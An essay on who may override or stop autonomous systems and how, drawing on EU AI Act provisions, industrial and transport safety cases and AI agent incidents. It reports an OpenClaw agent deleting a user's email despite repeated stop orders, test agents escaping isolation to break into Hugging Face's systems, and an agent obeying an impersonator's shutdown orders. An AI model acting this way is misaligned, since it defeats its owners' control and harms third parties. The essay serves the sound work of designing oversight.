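# Who should be able to override an autonomous system, how the order reaches it, and why to test this before an incident

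## What an override is and what it needs in order to work

An autonomous system acts without a person approving each step. Examples include driverless cars, factory robots, automated trading systems and AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as software, accounts and devices. An override is any act by which a person or safety mechanism replaces, pauses or ends what an autonomous system is doing. The strongest override is a stop, which ends the system's operation in whole or in part. Laws about stopping machines predate the current debate about AI. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) cites an 1893 act in which the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed.

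A small incident in February 2026 shows most of the difficulties. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through a messaging app. She told it to go through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software compresses the earlier part of a session to make room, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent started deleting emails. Screenshots described by Willison (2026) show Yue asking at 6:00 pm what was going on, then typing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the deletions continued. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed the processes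 there, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

PC Gamer (2026) reproduced a reply telling Yue that the single word "stop" would have aborted the task. She never sent that word on its own. OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists twenty English phrases that abort a task when they make up the whole message, including all three of Yue's orders. By default, anything else a user types during a task only steers it. OpenClaw apparently had a working stop command that Yue was entitled to use, but it didn't help her. The account relies on Yue's own posts, which is why the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) uses the word "reportedly". Only email was at stake, but speakers discussed the case on the main stage at that year's Mobile World Congress, and Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*,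 asked whether responsibility lay with the user, the developer or the lack of regulation.

### Five things people mean by "override"

There are milder remedies than killing the processes, and European law distinguishes some of them. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. It separately lists the ability to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar means.

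Reversing a single decision changes one result but leaves the system running, so it doesn't prevent the next action. It also works only while the action can still be undone. A bank, for example, can reverse a fraudulent payment if it catches it in time. Yue could have restored a message from the trash while the agent worked through another batch.

A pause is meant to be temporary, so it needs a condition for restarting the system. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after reports of its agents behaving in unexpected ways on government websites. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI halts AI training over rouge agents* (2026), the company said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. This is a weak restart condition for anyone outside the company because it depends on OpenAI's own confidence.

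Withdrawing permissions leaves the system running but takes away the accounts and tools it acts through. This is often the most attractive option for AI agents because, as Perez explains, a model that "sends an email" only produces a request. A separate, conventional program holds the passwords and digital keys and turns the request into an email. If someone cancels those credentials, the model can keep producing requests to that account, but they have no effect. Cutting off the agent's access to the mailbox would probably have saved Yue's email without anyone touching the Mac mini.

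Manual takeover puts a person in the system's place. It suits work that can't be left undone, such as steering a moving car, and it depends on a capable person being there. That condition can stop being met even if the system itself hasn't changed. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) give the example of a self-driving car whose safety arrangements rely on a driver to take over in heavy rain or after a sensor failure. If the owner starts using the car to transport children, those arrangements no longer work, because children can't take over.

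An operator who decides to stop a system completely must still choose how much to shut down. In *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from the Georgetown research centre CSET, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out that an operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and block one network address or many. A broader shutdown or block disrupts more unrelated activity. They suggest looking for the least disruptive intervention that will halt the incident. This is sensible advice, but it assumes that someone has worked out where the incident is coming from.

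### Overseeing a system and controlling it

Yue could see what the agent was doing, but for several minutes she could not do anything about it. Regulations and policies often use the phrase "human oversight" for both monitoring a system and being able to intervene. Manheim and Homewood argue that this confusion is harmful because an organisation can satisfy a vague requirement without being able to prevent anything.

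They distinguish control from oversight by timing and by level. Control is operational and happens before or during the system's work, through a programmed limit, for example, or a person who can shut the system down. Oversight either comes afterwards, as when a reviewer goes through logs of past errors, or belongs to policy and governance. From research on company boards, they take a definition of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", whereas a board that oversees watches others act. Oversight can also happen in real time, with a person monitoring the system or waiting for an alarm, but it then prevents harm only if that person has some control. An engineer who is alerted by an anomaly detector but has no means of intervening can only document the accident.

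It is not always clear whether a person is overseeing a system or is part of it. An automated production line with a human inspector who rejects faulty goods can be described as a machine under oversight or as a single system with human control built in. Manheim and Homewood treat the choice as a management decision with practical consequences, since under the second description the designer has to plan for the inspector's failures as well as the machine's.

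Human control also has hard limits. A fuel injector works too fast for anyone to supervise in real time. Software changes can be slow enough to watch, but even the programmers working on a complex system often do not understand what a given change will do. And some jobs consist of approving whatever the computer has decided, in a system that nobody designed to give weight to the approver's judgement. Saying that there is "a human in the loop" therefore means little without knowing what that human can see, what they can change, and whether they can do it in time.

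Perez thinks oversight is the wrong place to start, because a stop is a fail-safe for when ordinary supervision has already failed. A stop also need not involve a human. For example, certified flight-control systems can take control away from the pilots. This seems compatible with the distinction between oversight and control, since Manheim and Homewood also count purely technical limits as control.

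### Perez's four questions

Article 14 requires the developer (the organisation that builds the system or the AI model inside it) to provide a way to interrupt the system. It requires the deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own work) to ensure that people oversee it. Neither duty specifies who may order a halt or on what grounds. Perez argues that this gap comes from thinking of stopping a system as pressing a button, and proposes four questions to consider instead.

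Perez uses four terms to describe an override. Technical affordances cover what anyone can stop, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects. Interruption authority covers who may stop it, under what conditions and over whose objection. Epistemic triggers are the evidence or events that justify an override. Epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts when people decide whether the evidence is good enough.

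The example of a train shows how the last two questions differ. Smoke in a carriage is a trigger, while standing determines whether a passenger's report of it is enough or a driver or controller must confirm it first. On current British trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations the alarm only alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. Perez works through four kinds of system this way.

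| System | What a stop does | Who may order it | What evidence justifies it | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Halts the steps at once, usually safely | Anyone present | A hazard in plain view | Any bystander's |
| Process plant | Brings the plant down in stages | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Thresholds in technical standards and licences | Certified experts' and regulators' |
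| Railway | Halts a train, with effects on others nearby | Passengers can raise the alarm; drivers and controllers check and act | Signals and events that the rulebook assigns to each role | Passengers' and staff's |
| AI agent | Halts one part while others may continue | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Largely the company's own judgement | Scattered among developer, deployer and user |

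Yue clearly met three of the four conditions. She owned the agent, she could see on her screen what it was doing, and she needed no expertise to know that deleting the inbox was wrong. The outcome depended on the fourth condition, whether she could stop the agent from where she was standing.

### Authority in one place, capacity in another

Override authority is the recognised right to order an override without asking anyone else first. Capacity to stop is the technical means of stopping the system. Anyone within reach of an escalator's stop button has both, but in larger systems different people tend to hold them.

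Perez reconstructs the clearest recent example, from June 2026. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic publicly released the model Claude Fable 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and to Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected organisations could use. The department had no means of cutting off users itself. Anthropic could do so, but it had no way of sorting users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the method of bypassing safeguards that the government had cited.

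Nobody in this case doubted that the models could be taken offline. The dispute was over the other three questions. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent statutory process. It also argued that the bypass was narrow and already known. The directive remains unpublished and its legal basis unstated, so even "recognised right" probably overstates the authority behind it.

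Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control of a shutdown mechanism its "intervention owner", who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Anyone with authority to order a stop therefore needs to know in advance who the intervention owner is and how to reach them. Separating authority from technical control also helps explain why nobody stopped a system. In a study of AI incidents, Perez coded missing authority and missing capacity as separate reasons. Sometimes the person who can see the danger has neither authority nor capacity. Perez imagines an AI agent letting a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child who has no account on the system and does not understand it.

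### When stopping is itself dangerous

Pressing the stop button is the sensible default on an escalator, because people can still use a halted escalator as a staircase. The emergency stop is abrupt enough that it can injure riders, so engineers provide a gentler "glide stop" for ordinary halts. People also sometimes fail to press the button when they should. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee halted the steps. But stopping is on balance the safe choice, so it is reasonable to put the button within everyone's reach.

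A chemical plant is different because the running process helps keep it safe by holding heat, pressure and reactive material in check. Cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment may cause the accidents the shutdown was meant to prevent, such as a runaway reaction, a vessel under too much pressure or a cloud of toxic gas. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a fixed order that its designers worked out beforehand. When a court halts an imminently dangerous operation, US workplace-safety law likewise allows for people to carry out the shutdown "in a safe and orderly manner". Standards for industrial machinery similarly distinguish a stop that removes power immediately from one that first brings the machine to a controlled halt.

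The same physics affects who gets to decide. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, but gave the power to order one to the qualified operator in charge of the unit. Perez reads this as an answer to the gap between the person who notices a hazard and the person entitled to act on it. This compromise delays the shutdown whenever the employee is right.

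The plant's operators are steering towards a safe state, a condition in which a halted system does no further harm and can be left alone. An escalator is in a safe state once it stops. An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands, so when the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let planes already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". Whether a condition is safe can also depend on who is present. Manheim and Homewood mention a driverless vehicle that pulls over and waits for instructions. This is fine with a passenger aboard to notice that something is wrong, but less safe on a delivery run with nobody inside.

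A safe state is harder to define for AI agents. A halted agent can leave behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and a clean stop has to deal with each of them. A minor example is OpenClaw, where background processes started by the agent need their own kill command, and the documented way to issue it is to ask the agent. Article 14 requires that a high-risk system be able to halt "in a safe state" but, as Perez notes, leaves open what counts as one. Reaching a safe state also doesn't undo the damage already done. If an agent has diverted electricity from a country's desalination plants, shutting it down does not immediately restore the water supply.

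The candidates for override authority differ in which of these difficulties they handle well. The person nearest the danger often sees it first and can act without finding anyone else. A named, trained operator knows the order in which the system has to be shut down, and is someone others can warn. The machine's own safety layer can react to a sensor reading before anyone understands what is happening. The developer knows how the system works and may be able to cut off the underlying model for every deployer at once. The state can order a stop that a company has commercial reasons to delay.

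## The case for letting whoever is nearest the danger stop the system

Someone standing beside a machine usually knows that it is hurting a person before anyone in a control room does. If that bystander has to find a supervisor, describe the problem and wait for a decision, the machine keeps running. Each step adds to the time to halt, which is the time from the start of a fault until the system stops acting. Letting anyone present stop the machine removes those steps. It also keeps safety from depending on one particular employee being at their post.

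The main reason to let whoever is nearest stop the system is that a needless stop does less harm than failing to stop when someone is in danger. Suppose it does a hundredth of the harm. Pressing the stop button is then better whenever the chance of real danger is above about one in a hundred, and a passer-by with no training can make that judgement. Waiting for someone better qualified makes sense only if their better judgement is worth the delay, which it almost never is when an escalator has caught someone's clothing.

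### What the emergency-stop standard requires

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the international standard for emergency stops on machines. It requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop function must be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode, but it must not impair protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The machine must then stay stopped, whatever start commands it receives, until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset itself must not restart the machine.

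A less famous clause, which matters more for the question of authority, requires designers to build the stop function so that a decision to use it "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". The person at the button doesn't have to wonder whether the machine will drop its load, because settling that was the designer's job. The designer chooses how fast the machine slows down and whether it needs to shut down in a set sequence, so that the stop creates no additional hazards and needs no further intervention. Designers apply most of the expertise years before the emergency, which makes it reasonable to let an untrained person press the button.

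The standard also shows the limits of this idea. It exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and it treats the stop as a complement to guards and other safeguards, never a substitute for them. A stop normally covers the whole machine, but designers may divide linked machinery into sections with separate buttons if halting everything would create hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. The part a button stops is called its "span of control".

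### Toyota's cord

Line workers at Toyota's assembly plants can interrupt production over problems as small as a missing bolt. Traditionally, they pull a cord that runs along the line within reach of every worker, although some plants now use buttons. Pulling the cord lights up the worker's station on an overhead board, called an andon, and plays a tune. A team leader then walks over to help.

The line keeps moving at first. If the worker and the team leader fix the problem before the car reaches a marked point at the end of the station, the leader cancels the call and production never stops. Otherwise the line halts at that point, where workers at neighbouring stations have also finished their current step. The leader restarts it once the car is fit to move on, and the team can look for the cause afterwards to keep the fault from recurring.

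Pulling the cord calls for help, and the line stops if no one deals with the problem first. Because a pull causes little disruption, workers can pull the cord on a mere suspicion. Whether they do also depends on how the company treats them, since a worker who expects a reprimand for slowing the line will let a faulty bolt pass. The delay before the line stops would be unacceptable if a machine had caught someone's arm, so a factory needs emergency stops as well as the cord.

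### Two accidents on one escalator

Toyota trains and pays the people who pull its cord, but an escalator's stop button relies on strangers, so it is a harder test of letting anyone stop a machine. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, aged 40, fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that surveillance footage shows about twelve people walking past before a passer-by called 911 after roughly 18 minutes. Two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, Perez notes. Nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee halted the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

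Everyone who walked past had the authority and the ability to stop the escalator. The two who pulled at him evidently saw that he was in trouble. This is a problem for the case for wide authority, because a right shared by everyone present gives no one a particular reason to think the job is theirs.

The footage became public in mid-May. Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death* reports that the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, then began using digital signs to show riders where the red buttons are. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. This time someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes, according to the press reports that Perez cites. WHDH (2026) identified that person as the rider just ahead of her. Axios (2026) reported that the woman went to hospital with what the MBTA described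 as a hand injury. The MBTA praised the rider, and its spokesperson repeated in Elevator World (2026) that "any member of the public can stop an escalator".

The July accident shows that an ordinary rider will use the button, on the same escalator where a dozen people had recently failed to, but not that the campaign was the reason. In July the nearest person was a few steps away when the accident happened, whereas the people who passed McCluskey came upon a man already lying there before dawn, and some of them were on a parallel staircase. Riders may also have learned about the button from news coverage of a death on that escalator, not from the signs. And because the campaign followed an unusually bad failure, the next accident was likely to go better anyway.

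Boston riders had also pressed these buttons long before the campaign. NBC10 Boston describes someone pressing one at Back Bay station in 2011, when people on their way to a hockey victory parade fell on top of one another. In September 2021 an escalator at the same station malfunctioned and badly injured several people, and CBS News reported that a passenger found and hit the red button. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes an entrapment in June 2026, after the signs went up, in which passers-by pressed the stop and rescuers freed the trapped person unhurt.

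On this evidence, the February accident looks more like an exception than the rule. Research on bystanders supports this. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot et al., 2020), which Perez cites, found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts recorded on CCTV. But a street fight is much easier to recognise as an emergency than a man lying at the foot of an escalator, and the Boston cases include only those that somebody thought worth reporting. To find out whether the campaign worked, someone would need to know how long it took to stop the escalator in every entrapment before and after the signs went up, across all the MBTA's escalators (177 in 2021).

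The person nearest the danger can also be an employee. At Rhode Island Avenue station in Washington, a station manager shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after a rider with a pushcart fell backwards, according to *2026.06.05 Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) from WMSC, the commission that oversees safety on the city's metro. This was faster than the stop at Davis in July. Staff are still needed even when anyone may stop the system, and relying on passengers alone would be risky early in the morning, when there are few of them.

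### Pranks, falls and untraceable hands

Washington's transit authority, unlike Boston's, once left its escalator stop buttons unpublicised because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. In 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider, the authority ordered prominent signs. Greater Cleveland RTA's *Escalator safety* now advises riders to learn where the stop buttons are before they board.

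The officials' fear was reasonable, given how abrupt an emergency stop is. But hiding the button hinders rescuers at least as much as pranksters, because a prankster has time to look for it and a person watching someone choke does not. Replacing the emergency stop with the gentler glide stop would reduce the falls, but in Washington's version the steps could travel up to 60 inches (about a metre and a half) before stopping, which is a long way for someone whose shirt is already caught in the machinery.

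The more common solution is to keep the button visible and punish people who misuse it. London's railway byelaws forbid stopping an escalator except in an emergency, and a separate byelaw prohibits using any emergency system "without reasonable cause". Breaking either can lead to a fine. The wording rightly leaves room for honest mistakes, because a penalty for being wrong would deter the people the button is for. Fines haven't ended misuse on the railways, but the resulting delays are little reason to remove the alarms. Greater Anglia, a British train operator, recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

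Fining someone also requires knowing who pressed the button. Perez points out that when everyone present can stop a machine, it may be impossible to trace responsibility to anyone. In *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.* (1997), a Maryland court refused to infer from an escalator accident alone that the store operating the escalator had been negligent. An injured rider may therefore recover nothing from either the store or the unknown person who pressed the button. Toyota's cord doesn't have this problem because the board shows which workstation the call came from. Cameras now provide some of this information in stations, as the footage from Davis shows. Operators can make tracing easier still by recording which button someone pressed and when.

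None of these objections outweighs the case for letting people nearby stop an escalator. Misuse is mostly an inconvenience, and sudden stops injure some riders, but far less seriously than a failure to stop can. The objections prevail when a wrongful stop can do as much damage as the original fault.

### Anyone may recommend, the operator may order

California's refinery standard, in force since October 2017, requires employers to guarantee any employee's right to recommend a partial or complete shutdown and the qualified operator's right to order one. Because the operator has this authority, a shutdown doesn't have to wait for a manager who is worried about lost production.

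The standard applies only to petroleum refineries. In the rest of US industry, federal rules on hazardous processes assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators, and an employee who notices the danger has much less power to act. The Supreme Court recognised in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) that workers may refuse tasks they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. Walking away makes that worker safer, but the plant keeps running with everyone else inside.

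California's compromise keeps the advantage of having many observers without letting any of them shut down a unit in the wrong order. But it still depends entirely on one person's response, and qualified people can misread a situation. Control-room staff at DuPont's La Porte plant did so in 2014, during a gas leak that killed four workers.

Toyota's cord and California's rule both let a large group raise the alarm and a smaller group decide how to respond. If the smaller group does nothing, Toyota's assembly line stops, but the refinery unit keeps running. Stopping by default is better wherever the halted system would be in a safe state, because an unanswered warning then leads to lost production rather than a death. The refinery can't simply copy this default, but it could require the operator to answer each recommendation within a fixed time.

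### Who would press the button on an AI agent

Whoever is nearest to an AI agent's mistakes may be a colleague of the person who launched it, a stranger receiving its emails, or a company whose servers it has entered. In July 2026 it was Hugging Face. OpenAI was running an internal test with about 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart. By Perez's account, the agents found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, where 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents.

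This supports the argument for the nearest party, since the victim acted well before the developer had worked out that its own agents were responsible. But Hugging Face stopped only the intrusion into its own systems, and it could hardly have asked for a halt to the agents themselves without knowing whose they were. It also had a security team, whereas the child in Perez's example of an overheating oven has no equivalent of the escalator's red button. A fairly obvious and old remedy for the oven is a physical switch that cuts the heat regardless of what the agent requests.

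A stop that anyone can use is harder to design for agents that work only through software. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026), another work that Perez draws on, documents an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. An escalator's stop button can't be misused this way because it only stops the escalator. An agent that takes stop orders through an ordinary chat window can receive any other instruction there too. A public stop would therefore need its own channel that could halt the agent but not direct it, and the system would need to check a person's identity before letting them restart the agent.

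Even then, misuse would be a bigger problem than on an escalator, where a prankster has to be in the station to press the red button. Anyone in the world could press an online button, and a simple program could press it thousands of times an hour. A partial solution, based on the idea of a span of control, would be to give members of the public the right to stop an agent's dealings with them, such as its emails to their address or its changes to their account, while its work for other people continues. False alarms would then mostly affect the person who raised them. Anything wider could follow the Californian model, with outsiders able to recommend a full stop and a named operator required to respond.

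The deployer's employees could reasonably have more power than this, since the company knows who they are. Toyota's cord is probably the better model for them. Any employee could flag an agent's behaviour, and the agent would pause before its next irreversible action unless a responsible person cleared it within a few minutes. This would suit an agent that sends invoices or deletes records, but would be a poor fit for one whose work other systems need from minute to minute.

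Being close to the agent doesn't always help, either. Perez describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time. No single step would justify a stop, and each person it deals with sees only a small part of the pattern. He also describes an agent that sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. People nearby can help guard against visible, local mistakes, but giving more of them a stop button wouldn't do much good in either of these cases.

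No AI company appears to have publicly reported giving every affected employee, let alone the public, a button of this kind. Perez compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Microsoft's standard for responsible AI, and concluded that no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a model that is already running. Some firms may have unpublished internal arrangements. Staufer and colleagues reviewed thirty deployed agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries.

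## The case for a named and trained operator

Some systems, such as refinery units, take skill to shut down. An organisation can teach that skill to people it chooses beforehand. Colleagues then know whom to call, and managers can plan shifts so that the post is never empty. Afterwards, an investigator can ask whoever held the post why they stopped the system or let it run. Asking the dozen people who walked past the trapped man at Davis station would not have produced a useful answer.

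A named operator may also catch faults that bystanders cannot see. For example, someone whose job is to read an AI assistant's whole log can notice gradual drift in its behavior that the people it emails would miss.

The weakness of naming one operator is that everything depends on that person's decision. If the operator is slow, frightened or unsure of their authority, nobody else can act in their place. Trained people know more than passers-by, so the case for a named operator depends on how often they fail to use what they know, and whether an organisation can reduce those failures.

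### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Two articles of the EU AI Act come close to requiring a named and trained operator for high-risk AI. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, concerns the system's design. The developer must build oversight measures into the system, or specify measures for the deployer to put in place, in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to override and interrupt the system, understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article requires only awareness of this bias and sets no limit on how often overseers may approve a wrong answer.

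The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

*Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It doesn't specify what the authority is for, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. One company could appoint an overseer who may halt the system at once, another could appoint one who must ask the head of sales first, and both could plausibly claim to comply.

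Article 26 does contain a duty to suspend use, but it falls on the deployer as an organisation. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and tell the developer or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. Perez points out that the developer writes those instructions and that the deployer gets no independent means of discovering the risks. Neither article states what follows if a stop fails, comes too late or is wrongful.

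Companies have tended to interpret the staffing duty loosely. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Such a chart shows who reports to whom, but not who may switch a system off without asking permission.

Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also softened a separate duty on companies, which once had to ensure that their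 staff had sufficient AI literacy and now have to take measures to support its development.

Another amendment moved machinery into the part of Annex I that already covered cars, trains and aircraft. The Act applies to products in that part mainly through each sector's own rules, so Articles 14 and 26 will apply more directly to a recruitment tool than to a factory robot or a driverless car. For robots and cars like these, and for everything else until the end of 2027, organisations have to decide for themselves who has the authority.

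### The platforms that kept pumping

Piper Alpha, the worst offshore oil disaster, shows what can happen when a company hasn't clearly decided who has the authority to intervene. On 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded on the North Sea platform, which was run by the oil company Occidental. The disaster killed 167 men, according to the minister's statement in Hansard (1990) on Lord Cullen's public inquiry report.

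Two neighbouring platforms, Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan, sent their oil into the same export pipeline as Piper. While they kept pumping, oil could flow back towards the break on Piper and feed the fire. Piper's manager had no control over either platform. BTW Media describes the systems as physically interdependent but under separate authority.

A timeline in the Loss Prevention Bulletin, a chemical engineering journal, shows how little time there was. About twenty minutes after the first explosion, the gas line from Tartan ruptured and began releasing about three tonnes of gas a second. A second gas line failed at about 22:50, and the blast destroyed a rescue craft and killed six men it had just pulled from the sea. Claymore's gas line failed at about 23:20. Claymore had kept producing oil for roughly an hour after the first explosion.

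Cullen's inquiry put more emphasis on preparation than the popular account does. It concluded that the senior staff on Claymore and Tartan faced a type of emergency for which nobody had prepared them. The explosion had also cut communications with Piper, so they could see a fire in the distance without knowing how bad it was. In the popular account, Claymore's manager kept going because he had no permission from Occidental's control centre on shore to stop, and Tartan's was following a superior's instructions. If that were the whole story, a one-line rule giving each manager the right to shut down would have solved the problem.

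The two explanations are compatible. A manager who has never had to think about a fire on somebody else's platform will probably ring head office, even if he has the authority to shut down himself. Shutting down costs a lot of money immediately, while the benefit depends on facts he doesn't have.

It is hard to know how many lives an earlier shutdown would have saved. Halting the oil would have stopped it from feeding the fire that was heating the gas pipelines, but it would not have emptied those pipelines, which did much of the later damage.

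Piper's own manager had plenty of authority over his platform but gave almost no orders. Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years* quotes the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell as surmising that he probably knew smoke and fire had cut off the exits and the lifeboats, which may have contributed to his panic. Cullen concluded that conventional selection and training did not guarantee that a manager could make critical decisions under extreme stress. He recommended that companies choose managers partly for their ability to command, and give them regular practice in making emergency decisions.

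### Two people in charge of one rig

The problem on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was that it had two commanders. Transocean, which owned the rig, put an installation manager in charge while the rig was attached to a well and a captain in charge while it was travelling or in an emergency. The US Coast Guard's investigation traced this arrangement to a clerical error. The Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, had given it a classification that allowed dual command.

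The arrangement failed on 20 April 2010, when the rig was both attached to a well and in an emergency. Gas from the Macondo well had exploded, killing eleven people, and the Coast Guard found that authority did not pass immediately from the manager to the captain. The captain asked the manager's permission to activate the emergency disconnect, which was supposed to seal the well and release the rig. The subsea supervisor, Christopher Pleasant, who had come to the bridge to disconnect the rig, testified that the captain told him to calm down.

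The crew activated the disconnect about seven minutes after the first explosion. Lights on the panel changed, but the rig stayed attached, probably because the blast had damaged the lines to the equipment on the seabed. A quicker answer on the bridge might therefore have made no difference. The better opportunity was in the minutes before the explosion, when drilling mud was already spilling onto the deck but nobody had declared the emergency that would have put the captain in charge.

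### How senior the holder should be

Neither disaster supports giving such an expensive decision to someone more senior. The people who hesitated on Claymore and on the Deepwater Horizon's bridge were already among the most senior people offshore, and on the rig a more junior specialist had reached the right answer sooner. A senior manager can see consequences beyond the control room and has less reason to fear a reprimand, but each further level of management adds a phone call, and the person at the other end usually knows less about the fault and more about the cost of stopping.

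A better rule is to give the authority to stop the system to the most junior person who is always on duty and knows how to bring it to a safe state. California's refinery rule does roughly this by giving the authority to the unit's qualified operator. Senior managers can keep the decision to restart, which is seldom urgent and benefits from their wider view. This division also makes it easier for the operator to order a stop, because the stop only holds the system until someone else can look at the problem.

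The rule needs adjusting when a stop has wide effects. Halting a railway line or a bank's entire trading operation affects people whom the operator of one train or one program can't see. In those cases, the authority to order the stop should belong to someone who can see the whole network, such as the duty controller. The controller gets this authority because of where they work and what their screen shows, rather than their seniority, so there is still no need to call a director.

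### Advance delegation

Advance delegation is a written grant of override authority, made before any incident, that names who holds the authority and what triggers it. The holder then doesn't have to work out during an emergency whether the decision is theirs.

Railways have done this for well over a century. Perez quotes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which covered trains that stalled on the line. The rear guard had to go back "immediately" for at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner, and clip small explosive charges to the rail at set distances. A driver who set one off had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The rule specified who had the authority to stop a train, when and how to use it, and what to do if communication failed.

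A similar document for Claymore could have fitted on a card in the control room: if a connected platform reports a major fire, or has a visible fire and does not answer, the shift supervisor shuts down the export line and tells the manager afterwards. The loss of contact that left everyone uncertain would then have been a reason to stop. On the Deepwater Horizon, the document would have needed to state which event transferred command to the captain, and that either commander could disconnect without the other's consent.

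The grant should also name a deputy for when the holder is asleep or injured, state how much of the system the holder may stop, and protect the holder from punishment for an honest mistake. It needs a general clause for dangers that nobody foresaw, since a holder who has to find the right trigger on a list may conclude that an unlisted danger isn't their responsibility.

AI has little of this so far. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to describe in advance the conditions for a full shutdown. Perez goes further, arguing for an interruption plan, agreed before deployment, that binds everyone whose cooperation is needed to stop the system. For an AI agent, this may include the deployer, the company running the model and the firm whose servers host the agent's software. Their position would be similar to that of Claymore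 and Tartan, because each firm could shut down only its own part.

Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, wants to build authorisation into military systems. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed period and abort unless it received the required authorisation. The level required would depend on the target. A drone could reposition itself freely, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. This works well when a commander is too slow to respond, because the system then doesn't act. However, aborting is a poor default for a weapon defending a ship against an incoming missile. The article is also an opinion piece with no test results.

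### Pilots who land anyway

Airline pilots have a nearly perfect advance delegation, and they mostly don't use it. An approach is unstable when the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high as it nears the runway. Airlines set the limits in writing, and a crew outside them must go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again. The crew is highly trained, holds the controls and needs nobody's permission. Yet only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to a 2017 study for the Flight Safety Foundation by Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis. Perez, who cites the study, concludes that neither the means of stopping nor a rule requiring it makes people decide to stop.

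The figure makes pilots' response to danger look worse than it is, because most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing. A go-around also carries its own risks, since it is a demanding manoeuvre that crews seldom fly. Pilots who continue may be judging, often correctly, that this approach is recoverable.

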